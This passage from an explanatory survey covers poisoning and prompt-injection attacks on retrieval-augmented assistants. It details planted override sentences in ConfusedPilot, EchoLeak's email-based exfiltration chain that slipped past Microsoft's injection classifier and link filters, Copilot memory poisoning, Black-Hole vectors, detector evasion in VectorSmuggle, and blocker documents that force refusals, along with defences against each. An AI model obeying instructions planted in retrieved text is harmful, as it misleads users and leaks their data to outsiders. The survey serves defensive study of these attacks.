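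In the tests by Zou and colleagues, a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of the planted passages also rejected a large share of the genuine ones. The black-box passages consist of an ordinary question and fluent text from GPT-4, so nothing in them looks unnatural. The white-box passages were only slightly easier to detect, partly because perplexity is averaged over the whole passage. If 10 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1/10,000, come before 40 normal tokens, each with a probability of 1/10, the gibberish alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole passage has a perplexity of about 40. A filter that scored short stretches separately would flag the opening but would still miss the black-box passages.

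The description of this experiment doesn't identify the model that calculated perplexity. It names cl100k_base, a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign probabilities to them. The general conclusion doesn't depend on this test alone. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (2025), which measured its own adversarial passages with GPT-2, notes that adding enough natural language lowers a passage's perplexity and may get it past a simple filter.

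The other cheap defences had these effects on the black-box attack:

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Removing exact duplicates | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| Paraphrasing the question | 87% | 93% | 79% |

Removing duplicates had no effect because the filter compared hashes, short fingerprints of a text that change if a single character does, and GPT-4 had worded each planted passage differently. A filter for near-duplicates might catch the five passages because they all open with the same question, but the attacker could vary the opening, and an attack with one passage per question leaves no duplicates.

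Paraphrasing rewrites the user's question before the search, so that it no longer matches the wording the attacker prepared for. It helped a little, because some planted passages dropped out of the results. The attack evidently still works when the wording changes, which matters because real users rarely phrase a question exactly as an attacker expects. Xu and colleagues also list several attacks that tune passages against a sample of likely questions instead of a single wording.

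Retrieving more passages was the most effective of these measures. With 50 passages instead of five, the five planted ones made up only about 10% of the text, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. That is still high given how heavily genuine passages outnumbered planted ones, perhaps because lower-ranked passages are less likely to contain the answer. Zou and colleagues found that the success rate rises again when the attacker plants more passages. The defender also has to process ten times as many passages for every question.

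### RobustRAG

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that limits how much influence any one passage can have, rather than trying to recognise false passages. For some questions, this produces a mathematical guarantee.

The system divides the retrieved passages into small groups, or handles each one alone, and asks the model to answer the question from each group separately. A planted passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer. The harder part is combining the answers, since "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One method extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword and drops those below a threshold:

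μ = min(α × n, β)

Here n is the number of groups that gave an answer instead of "I don't know", and the operator chooses α and β. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Suppose the employee's question about leave retrieves 10 passages, and the system handles each one separately. Four genuine passages give 16 weeks, one planted passage gives 26 and five contain no answer. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, the threshold is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The system keeps "16 weeks", which has a count of four, and drops "26 weeks", which has a count of one. If the attacker plants a second passage in place of one that contains no answer, n rises to 6 and the threshold to 1.8. "26 weeks" now has a count of two, so both figures reach the final prompt.

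For longer answers, RobustRAG builds the response token by token. It adds up the next-token probabilities the model computes from each group and picks the token with the highest total if its lead is large enough. Otherwise it uses the token the model would have chosen without any retrieved text. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.

The guarantee is simplest for multiple-choice questions decided by a plain vote. If the genuine passages put the right answer ahead by more than k′ votes, k′ planted passages cannot overturn it, whatever they contain. With the keyword method, an attacker who plants k′ passages can control whether keywords with middling counts are kept, so the procedure generates an answer for every possible combination of those keywords. If even the worst answer is correct, the question is certified. The guarantee holds even when the attacker knows everything about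 the defence, which most filters cannot offer.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, Xiang and colleagues report that their defended system answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, slightly more than the 69% of an ordinary RAG system. The defended system could certify 38% of the questions. It cut the success rate of actual attacks, using PoisonedRAG and planted commands, from over 90% to around 10%. These results are also on older models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5). *RAGSentinel* (2026) overstates the guarantee by describing it as proof that accurate responses are always returned, since it covers 38% of questions.

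RobustRAG's guarantee also depends on how many passages the attacker can get into the results. Xiang and colleagues mainly study one planted passage among 10, which they consider realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top-ranked sites. PoisonedRAG plants five for each question, and nearly all of them are retrieved. An attacker could therefore try to defeat RobustRAG by planting more passages. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that once false passages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't answer accurately from the passages alone.

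RobustRAG therefore suits some stores better than others. News events appear on many websites, so the right answer gets plenty of votes. A company's leave policy might appear in only one document, so a single planted passage is enough to produce a tie, and counting votes can't settle which figure is right. Defending such a store requires knowing which document is authoritative, and the text of the passages doesn't reliably show that.

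Isolation also has practical drawbacks. Handling 10 passages separately takes 10 calls to the model plus a final one, although the 10 can run in parallel. The system may also fail to answer a question that needs facts from two passages if those passages are in different groups. Larger groups make this less likely but leave fewer votes, and if all the passages are in one group, RobustRAG becomes an ordinary RAG system.

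### Newer filters and what success rates hide

Other recent defences use additional evidence about the passages or the model. *RAGSentinel* describes AstuteRAG as first drawing out what the model already knows, then comparing it with the retrieved text and judging which is more reliable. This should help with public facts, such as who wrote a song, but it can't help much with a private leave policy that the model has never seen. CrAM judges how credible passages are by their consistency, which again favours whichever side has more passages.

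*RevPRAG* (2024) uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while answering, to detect replies based on poisoned text. An operator needs access to these activations, which commercial services generally don't provide. RAGuard, from *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), belongs to the group of defences that Xu and colleagues describe as filtering retrieved candidates before the model sees them.

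Nearly all of these defences act after the false document is already in the store. Xu and colleagues count 42 attack papers that mainly target the stage before retrieval, but only four defence papers that mainly protect it. They also observe that many later defences rely on poisoned text looking abnormal, while the newer attacks produce fluent passages that fit in with their surroundings.

The filters are hard to compare by their published success rates. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, run the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without the defence. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, they find that existing defences stop some attacks but can also introduce the attacker's answer where it would not otherwise have appeared. A single success rate doesn't separate these new failures from the attacks the defence failed to stop. If an attack works on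 90 of 100 questions, and a defence stops 85 of those but causes five new failures among the other 10, the reported rate falls from 90% to 10%, and the defence caused half of the remaining failures.

Dahal and Xiong also separate replies that mention the target answer from those that endorse it, a distinction the *Phantom of the Opera* reply illustrates. Changing the criterion for success can change which defence ranks best. An operator choosing between two filters should check how each study counted a success, and test both filters on clean questions as well as poisoned ones.

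## Planted documents in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on systems they had built, so it was unclear whether planted text could also work in a commercial product with its own defences. Two disclosures about Microsoft 365 Copilot suggest that it can. Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, and it answers questions using emails and files that the user has permission to read. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines attacks in which an employee plants a document on a shared drive. In EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, an outside attacker sends an email.

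### ConfusedPilot: a false sales report

The attacker in ConfusedPilot can save a file to the company's SharePoint drive and share it with colleagues, as most office workers can. She doesn't alter Copilot's software or other people's questions, and she doesn't need access to the victim's other documents.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues illustrate the attack with a fictional company. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report showing that fleece jacket sales rose in every region. Eve, who works under her, writes a false report claiming that sales fell and that the company should close its operations there. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot how fleece jackets are selling.

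The false report was not enough by itself. Copilot described both reports, named their authors and linked to each. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a failed attack, because Bob would probably notice the contradiction and investigate. The automatic check used for PoisonedRAG would have counted the attack as a success, because it only looked for the target answer somewhere in the reply.

Eve then added a sentence claiming that her report overrides all others, and Copilot gave only her version. The sentence worked at the beginning, middle or end of the document. When she also asked Copilot, on privacy grounds, not to cite the report, the link to her file disappeared, so Bob lost his easiest way of checking who had written it. A further sentence marking the report as confidential made Copilot refuse to answer the question, which harms availability rather than integrity.

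These sentences are instructions hidden in a retrieved document. Eve's wording is fixed and, unlike a PoisonedRAG passage, doesn't need to be tuned for a particular question. RoyChowdhury and colleagues argue that it therefore affects the answer to any question on the subject.

The paper reports how long the attacks took but not how often they succeeded. Its sample replies combine the revenue figures from Alice's report with the percentage declines from Eve's, and the paper doesn't explain whether Copilot produced this mixture or someone made a copying error.

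RoyChowdhury and colleagues timed the attack by filling a SharePoint drive with documents generated from HotpotQA and repeating the same question until the answer changed. With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one planted document, the override took effect after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 planted documents, it took 406 seconds. When the attacker had access to only half of the 500 genuine documents, it took about 10 minutes. The longest delay in any test was 712 seconds, or about 12 minutes, for the sentence that makes Copilot refuse to answer.

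### The confused deputy

The name ConfusedPilot refers to the "confused deputy" problem, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. A deputy is a program with more authority than some of the people who can influence it. It becomes confused when someone with less authority gets it to use its authority for them.

Copilot is the deputy in this attack, because it selects and summarises documents for Bob. Eve has no authority over what Bob learns from Alice's report, but she gains some control over what Copilot selects by writing instructions that it follows.

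Ordinary permission checks don't catch this attack because every step is allowed. Eve is allowed to create the file, Bob is allowed to read it, and Copilot is allowed to read whatever Bob can. The attack can therefore succeed even if Copilot only accesses data the user already has permission to view, as Microsoft maintains, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*.

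### Answers from deleted files

Copilot searches an index that it updates at intervals, so a deleted document can keep influencing its answers for a while. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long this lasted, both in text answers and in new documents they asked Copilot to write.

| What they removed | Influence on text answers | Influence on new documents |
|---|---|---|
| False text, keeping the file | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
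| The whole false file | 42 seconds | none |
| Genuine text, keeping the file | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| The whole genuine file | 164 seconds | none |

During this period, Copilot could still give Bob Eve's false figures, with a link to a missing page. In the paper's example, Copilot gave only Eve's version, even though her deleted report contained no override sentence. This seems inconsistent with the earlier failed attack, in which Copilot showed both reports, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

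The delay can also expose secrets without any planted text. If a manager shares a confidential file with the wrong person and deletes it before that person opens it, Copilot could still reveal its contents for nearly three minutes.

These periods are short, so an attacker would need some luck for a colleague to ask the right question within 42 seconds. They come from tests in 2024, and Copilot's timing may have changed since. The greater danger is that Bob copies the false answer into his own report. Copilot can then retrieve that report, and deleting Eve's file does not correct it.

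### EchoLeak: an email from outside

EchoLeak removes the need for an insider. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who can't log in to the company or ask Copilot anything, but can send an employee an email. The chain has four steps:

1. The attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions meant for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier to catch such instructions, and the researchers avoided it by wording them as requests to the human recipient.
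2. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files or messages.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive information from that material into a web address in its answer. A filter should have removed external links, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The address is presented as the location of an image, so the employee's program requests it automatically, and the request carries the information out. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites, but the researchers routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed.

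Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The attack still works only if the employee uses Copilot and Copilot retrieves the email. Aim Labs, the company's research team, described a way to make retrieval more likely, called "RAG spraying". The attacker sends either one long email that the system will cut into many chunks or several emails, to match a range of likely questions.

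Copilot is again a confused deputy, but the difference in authority is much larger here. The sender has no right to see any of the company's files, while Copilot can read everything the employee can. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes Aim Labs' researchers on the principle that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

### Microsoft's fix and the severity rating

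Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its research. The advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, classifies the flaw as "AI command injection". It describes it as "fully mitigated", requires no action from users and records no exploitation.

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to both records, an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. The scores rate the flaw itself and are not evidence that anybody lost data.

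There is no sign that the attack had a real victim, but a victim would have had trouble noticing it. The researchers' email contained instructions for Copilot not to mention the email, and the employee might have seen only a broken image. Company monitoring may also miss such attacks. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool connected to Gmail, the AI service's own servers sent the request carrying the stolen data, so the user's browser and company computers might have recorded nothing.

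Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production AI system, but that claim is too broad, and "first zero-click case" is easier to defend. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email led Copilot to collect information from the user's inbox and put it in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, regards EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

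### Who can write, what comes back and what suffers

| | ConfusedPilot | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the planted text | an employee who can share a file | anyone who can email an employee |
| What Copilot retrieves | the false report, with or without genuine ones | the email, with internal files or messages |
| Who asks the question | a colleague | the employee who received the email |
| Main harm | integrity: a false answer | confidentiality: data reaches an outsider |

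Both attacks act on the write path and need only the ability to add documents. Poisoning usually harms integrity, but EchoLeak is an exception because the attacker wants a particular answer only as a way to get data out of the company.

The attacks differ in how much they depend on the retrieval index and on the model following instructions in retrieved text. If Copilot treated everything it retrieved purely as information, EchoLeak would fail, because the email worked through its instructions rather than through false information. Eve's override would also fail, and Bob would see both reports again. The attacks using deleted files would still work, because they rely only on an outdated index.

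Every attack in the table requires Copilot to retrieve the planted text. Similarity search may matter less for EchoLeak, however. As one example of normal use, Reddy and Gujral describe an employee asking for a summary of recent emails. Copilot presumably selects those emails by date, so the attacker's email would only need to be recent. RoyChowdhury and colleagues believe that Copilot uses embeddings to find documents, but they tested it from the outside and don't claim to know its full design.

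The final part of EchoLeak exploited conventional web security problems and did not depend on retrieval or on the model following instructions. It used a gap in the link filter, automatic image loading and an overly permissive Teams service, which are easier to fix than the model. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing the less common links and embedded images from incoming external content. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon had responded more bluntly to a data leak in its workplace assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links.

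Stopping the model from following retrieved instructions is harder. Microsoft's Prompt Shield checks the user's prompt and the retrieved documents for signs of an attack, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues warn that even an accurate detector will miss some attacks and block some legitimate requests. A complete ban on following retrieved instructions would also make the assistant less useful. In their example, a user asks Copilot to summarise a sales report according to a tutorial on the company's drive, so Copilot has to follow the tutorial to complete the task.

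Reddy and Gujral recommend marking text from outside the company and telling the model never to follow instructions in it. This is a sensible defense against EchoLeak, though it works only if the model complies. It would do little against ConfusedPilot, because Eve's report comes from inside the company and would look as trustworthy as Alice's.

### Similar attacks in 2026

The closest successor to EchoLeak appeared in December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot found by Cato AI Labs, a network security company's research team. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) breaks the attacks into three steps: Copilot retrieves a malicious email while handling a legitimate request, interprets the instructions inside it, and reveals the data. The email could remain unread in the inbox throughout.

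The three attacks send data out in different ways. One again uses an image address, but routes the data through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Another uses a link in a saved file. The third has Copilot run code that sends the data out, although Microsoft's documentation described the environment where the code runs as closed to outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real-world attacks using them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

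ReLeak suggests that blocking the routes EchoLeak used to send data out did not solve the underlying problem. More than a year after that fix, Copilot could still retrieve an outsider's email and follow its instructions on what to do with the other retrieved material.

Two other Copilot flaws from 2026 look similar but don't involve a planted document, so cleaning the document store wouldn't help with them. SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis found in the enterprise version, also sent data out through an image address and Bing, but the instructions arrived in a link the victim had to click, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*. Reprompt, also found by Varonis, began with a click too and did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing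 Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports.

CoSnitch, a third set of flaws that Varonis found in Copilot, included a way to plant instructions in the assistant's long-term memory. When the victim asks Copilot to summarise a web page prepared by the attacker, Copilot saves the attacker's instructions for later sessions. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft rated the flaws 8.8 out of 10 and fixed them on its servers. Varonis warned that the planted instructions would survive a password change, the end of a session and even re-registering the device.

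## The Black-Hole attack: vectors that match most queries

The attackers of Copilot could only submit text, but an attacker who can write vectors directly can also choose where to place them in the store. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that vectors placed near the centre of the stored vectors match most queries, including ones the attacker has never seen.

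The Black-Hole attack mainly harms availability, because the planted vectors take the places of genuine results. An attacker who attaches false text to the planted vectors also harms integrity. The attack requires write access to the vectors and takes place in storage, after the embedding model has run.

### Why the centre is close to everything

Suppose a store holds three unrelated documents with the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between any two of them is 0. An attacker adds a fourth vector that points towards their average, roughly (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). Its similarity to every document is 0.58, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of all three. A vector that is the nearest neighbour of unusually many others is called a hub, and hubness is the tendency of high-dimensional data to contain hubs.

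Something similar happens with Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Let m₁ be the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of the vectors' individual coordinates. The average squared distance from a stored vector to the centroid (the average of all the vectors) is m₁. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen vectors is 2m₁, because both vary.

In two dimensions, individual distances differ so much from these averages that many vectors still have a neighbour closer than the centroid. With hundreds of dimensions, the differences even out. If every number varies independently with a variance of 1, the squared distances have these means and standard deviations:

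| Numbers per vector | To the centroid | To another vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 ± 2 | 4 ± 4 |
| 768 | 768 ± 39 | 1,536 ± 78 |

In 768 dimensions, another vector would have to be almost 10 standard deviations closer to a query than usual to be nearer than the centroid. The stored vectors also all lie at about the same distance from the centroid, which leaves the space around it nearly empty, so a vector planted there has few others nearby that could outrank it.

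Li and colleagues prove a more general version for vectors with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the centroid is closer to a typical vector than any of the other n − 1 vectors are, provided that:

2(m₁ − 2√(m₂t₂)) > (1 − 1/n)(m₁ + 2√(m₂t₁) + 2Lt₁)

Here t₁ = ln(2/δ) and t₂ = ln(2(n − 1)/δ). L is the largest variance in any direction, and m₂ measures how unevenly the variance is spread across directions. The left side is a lower limit on the squared distance to every other vector, and the right side is an upper limit on the squared distance to the centroid. The condition depends only on the logarithm of the store's size, so breaking it takes an enormous number of extra vectors. For a million embeddings of 768 numbers each, Li and colleagues calculate 1.830 on the left and 1.697 on the right, so the condition holds.

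Real embeddings fit the theorem less well. Li and colleagues embedded text from HotpotQA with three BGE models and measured how often a stored vector was closer to the centroid than to any other stored vector. By Euclidean distance, this held for 99% of vectors in a small store but only 39% to 66% in a store of 100,000. Under the theorem, it should hold for at least 90% even in a store of a million. The gap probably arises because real documents cluster by subject, so one leave policy often has another nearby.

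### One centre for each cluster

The attack therefore uses many local centroids. The attacker sorts the stored vectors into clusters, averages each cluster to get its centroid, and plants vectors at tiny random distances from it, with more in larger clusters. When Li and colleagues used clusters of about 100 vectors, the local centroid was the nearest neighbour at least 84% of the time by Euclidean distance and 74% by cosine similarity. The figures for queries were nearly the same as for documents. The attacker doesn't need to know the queries because they fall in the same regions as the documents they are meant to find.

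The attacker needs to know roughly where the centres are. Li and colleagues design four versions of the attack for attackers with different capabilities. An attacker who can read the whole store can calculate the centres exactly by averaging the vectors. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because the major products still return unencrypted vectors through their normal query interface.

An attacker can estimate a centroid well from a sample. The average of s randomly chosen vectors has an expected squared error of about m₁/s, so with 100 vectors this error is about 1% of the typical squared distance to the centroid. However, the attacker would need such a sample from every cluster.

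An attacker who can't read the stored vectors would have to embed similar text elsewhere and hope that its centres lie in the same places as the store's. That requires the right embedding model, down to the version. Li and colleagues embedded the same queries with versions 1 and 1.5 of BGE, then used each set to search a store built with version 1.5. The two sets of top 10 results overlapped by only 48% to 64%. For GTE, another model family, the two sets didn't overlap at all.

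### Share of queries affected

The main experiments in the April version of the paper used 100,000 vectors from each of three datasets, with 1,000 planted vectors (1%) spread over 100 clusters. The first figure in each cell is the share of queries with at least one planted vector in the top 10, and the second is the share of all top 10 places that planted vectors took. These are the results for an exhaustive search by cosine similarity:

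| Embedding model | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% / 94% | 94.9% / 81% | 94.0% / 83% |
| BGE | 99.5% / 95% | 87.7% / 71% | 92.3% / 81% |
| GTE | 87.2% / 73% | 77.1% / 58% | 80.2% / 65% |

Li and colleagues also tested three approximate indexes from the FAISS library: HNSW, which links neighbouring vectors in a graph; IVF-Flat, which sorts them into clusters; and IVF-PQ, which also compresses them. None gave reliable protection. The attack affected the fewest queries, 52.5%, for GTE with HNSW on MS-MARCO, but that index found only 23% of the correct neighbours even without an attack. Using Euclidean distance made the attack more effective, and it affected at least 99.6% of queries for Contriever.

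A revised version from October 2026 uses larger stores and reports somewhat weaker results. The attack affected up to 94.4% of queries, and planted vectors took 77% of the top 10 places on HotpotQA, 55% on MS-MARCO and 53% on Natural Questions. When the attacker planted 0.1% instead of 1%, these shares fell to 41%, 15% and 17%.

The planted vectors are a small proportion of the store, but there can still be many of them. In the full MS-MARCO collection of 8.8 million passages, 1% is about 88,000 vectors. PoisonedRAG, which plants five passages per question, could target about 17,700 questions with that many. The sudden arrival of 88,000 records should be noticeable, though perhaps not in a store that imports millions at a time.

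The attack is less effective on vectors made by methods that predate current embedding models. On three such collections of a million vectors each, it affected 18% to 41% of queries. These vectors have only 96 to 128 dimensions, so the result is consistent with the geometry, but the collections also differ from text embeddings in other ways.

Losing the genuine results also makes the answers worse. Li and colleagues attacked the store of LongRAG, a published RAG system. They measured answer quality by F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The score fell from 49.7 to 24.6 on HotpotQA, and from 20.9 to 3.2 on MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts. They suspect that the language model kept some of its accuracy on HotpotQA by using what it had learned in training.

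### Planted vectors and planted text

For comparison, Li and colleagues used a version of PoisonedRAG to promote advertisements for 100 chosen queries. Every one of those queries returned at least one advertisement, but almost no ordinary queries did. The Black-Hole attack doesn't require the attacker to guess the question, as planting text does, but it needs many more entries.

Retrieving more passages weakened PoisonedRAG considerably but barely weakens the Black-Hole attack. In the April experiments with Contriever, planted vectors still made up 75% to 80% of the results when the system retrieved 50 instead of 10. Planted vectors from neighbouring clusters presumably fill the extra places.

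The Black-Hole attack is also mainly useful for disrupting the whole service or showing every user the same advertisement or instruction. An attacker who can write vectors and knows the target question doesn't need it, because they can copy that question's embedding and attach a false answer. An attacker who can also delete records has easier ways to disrupt the service, so the greatest risk comes from someone who can insert vectors but not delete them.

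An attacker can plant a vector that doesn't correspond to any text. For example, there may be no sentence whose embedding equals the average of a thousand other embeddings. A reviewer who reads only the text attached to the vector cannot tell where the vector lies.

Defenders can also use this mismatch to detect planted vectors, by embedding the attached text again with the same model and comparing the result with the stored vector. If 1% of the vectors are planted, a random sample of 300 records has about a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The check requires the store to keep the source text, and it should allow for small rounding differences.

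Embedding every document again with a new model would also defend against the attack, since it moves the centres and makes the attacker's prepared vectors useless. Li and colleagues consider this too expensive to do often. For a collection of 138 million documents, they estimate that it would cost $166 or $1,079, depending on which of two OpenAI models the operator uses, or take more than 10 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. It seems affordable as a single clean-up after an attack but poor as a routine defence, particularly for stores with billions of documents.

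### Defences and what they cost in search quality

Four of the defences that Li and colleagues tested transform the vectors to reduce hubness. CL2 subtracts the average vector from every vector and rescales the result to length 1. ZN rescales each dimension to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the store. noHub recalculates the embeddings to spread them more evenly while trying to preserve their neighbours. TCPR changes the query, removing the part that points towards the centre of its nearest neighbours.

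A fifth defence removes suspected hubs. It takes about 1% of the vectors from each cluster as test queries and counts how often each stored vector appears in the results. It then deletes any vector that appears more than twice as often as the median, calculated only from vectors that appear at least once. If the median is two, for instance, it deletes a vector that appears five times.

The ranges below cover the three datasets, using Contriever and exhaustive search. The last column gives the share of the original top 10 results that the system still returned when there was no attack.

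| Defence | Top 10 places taken by planted vectors | Original top 10 kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81–94% | 100% |
| TCPR | about 0.1% | 1–2% |
| ZN | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| CL2 | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| Removing suspected hubs | 1–32% | over 99% |

TCPR stops the attack by nearly destroying the search, probably because the relevant documents lie in the direction it removes. It is less clear how much CL2 harms the search, because the last column measures only how much the results changed, and some of the new passages may have been just as relevant as those they replaced.

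Removing suspected hubs appears to work best by a wide margin, but it left planted vectors in 32% of the places on Natural Questions. Li and colleagues attribute this to legitimate vectors in that dataset that are also hubs, which makes the planted ones harder to separate. The method also needs an extra round of searches, which becomes impractical for very large stores. In the revised paper, they also find that detection works against only some of the four versions of the attack.

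### VectorSmuggle and anomaly detectors

General-purpose anomaly detectors, which learn what normal vectors look like and flag unusual ones, are a possible alternative. VectorSmuggle, a project that Jascha Wanger of the security company ThirdKey released in 2026, tested how well they recognise altered vectors. The attacker here is an insider, or someone who has compromised the pipeline, who wants to hide stolen data in vectors while keeping search working. This attack harms confidentiality. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* explains that data loss prevention products, which scan documents and network traffic for secrets, can't read embeddings.

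Wanger used two standard detectors. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags vectors that are separated after only a few splits. One-Class SVM draws a boundary around the normal vectors. The main test used 68 chunks of invented personal data embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model, with 27 clean vectors for training and 41 for testing. Each detector's score is its AUC, the probability that it rates a random altered vector as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

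| Alteration | Isolation Forest | One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Offset: adding the same amounts to every vector | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise: adding small random amounts | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Scaling: changing a vector's length | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Rotation: turning every vector in the same way | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The detectors clearly caught offset and this level of noise, although halving the noise lowered the scores to 0.64 and 0.80. Help Net Security reports that the detectors also caught scaling reliably, but the scores for scaling are below chance. Scaling changed the vectors so slightly that they looked more normal to the detectors than the clean ones.

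Rotation is harder to detect because it preserves the length of every vector and the angles between them. The small rotation in the table also scored about 0.5 with four other embedding models, and on medical and question-and-answer collections with more than 26,000 chunks in total. Larger rotations can hide more data but are easier to detect. At 256 bytes of hidden data per vector, One-Class SVM scored about 0.9 on real embeddings. Help Net Security mentions a ceiling of 1,920 bytes, which is misleading on its own. At that level, One-Class SVM scored 1.00, and searches would fail because the vectors had lost nearly all resemblance to the originals.

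An attacker who knew the detector did much better. With full access to One-Class SVM, Wanger adjusted vectors until both detectors scored 0, meaning they rated every altered vector as more normal than every clean one. The altered vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals. The experiment tested only evasion, not whether such vectors could also carry hidden data.

These detectors may be even less suitable for the Black-Hole attack, which VectorSmuggle did not test. They look for vectors far from the rest, while the Black-Hole attacker plants vectors in the middle. Counting how often each vector appears in search results is a more direct test for hubs.

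### VectorPin: signing each vector

Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, uses signatures to detect changes to stored vectors. When the embedding model produces a vector, the embedding service creates a small record containing the model's name, a hash of the source text and a hash of the vector, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the record is genuine and that the stored vector still has the same hash. A tiny rotation changes the hash, so the check fails even if the altered vector looks normal.

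The scheme should also expose Black-Hole vectors, provided that the system rejects anything without a valid signature and the attacker doesn't have the private key. But if the system verifies only the 10 results of a search and all 10 are planted, it will reject every one and have nothing to give the language model, so the attacker will still have made the service useless for that question. The system can avoid this problem by checking vectors as they enter the store and regularly scanning those already there.

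Someone could copy a vector, its text and its signature from one company's collection into another's, and all the hashes would still match. VectorPin's signature can also cover optional fields for the record, collection and tenant, but an operator who leaves them empty has no protection against this kind of copying.

A signature proves where a vector came from but doesn't show that its source text is true. If an employee uploads document P, which states a false leave entitlement, the embedding service will process it like any other file and sign the vector. The text, the model and the vector all match, so P passes every check.

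## Blocker documents: making the system refuse to answer

A planted document can make the assistant refuse to answer rather than give a false answer. Suppose document P contained only the claim that the company's leave entitlement is under review and that nobody can confirm it. The assistant might then tell the employee that it doesn't have enough information, even though the retrieved passages include the genuine policy. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov call this jamming, and the planted text a blocker document, in *Machine Against the RAG*, a 2024 preprint that later appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025.

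Jamming harms availability. It takes place on the write path and requires the ability to add documents. The paper suggests that possible attackers include a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries, someone with a criminal record, and an employee hoping to hide customer complaints.

The attacker plants one document per question and can't change anyone else's documents. They know the exact wording of the question, but not which embedding model or language model the system uses or how many passages it retrieves. Knowing the wording is realistic for systems that fill in standard questionnaires or offer a fixed set of questions, but less so for an open chat box.

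### How to build a blocker

Like a PoisonedRAG passage, a blocker has one part that gets it retrieved and another that affects the answer. The first part is the target question itself. Blockers built this way appeared in the top five results for over 97% of target questions, and the search never returned them for any other test question.

The second part is meant to make the system refuse by claiming that it lacks the information, that an answer could encourage harm, or that an answer would be false or misleading. Shafran and colleagues compare three ways of producing this part.

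The simplest is an explicit instruction to ignore the other passages and give the chosen refusal, which is a form of prompt injection.

The second method uses another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, to write a text of about 30 words that would lead to the refusal. This is PoisonedRAG's method with a refusal as the target answer. For a question about where the film *Daddy's Home 2* was shot, GPT-4 wrote that details of the location were elusive, and the system refused to answer. Claude 3 Opus wrote a harmless description of the film, and the system answered normally. Replacing GPT-4 with Claude roughly halved the success rate. GPT-4 also declined to write some of the blockers.

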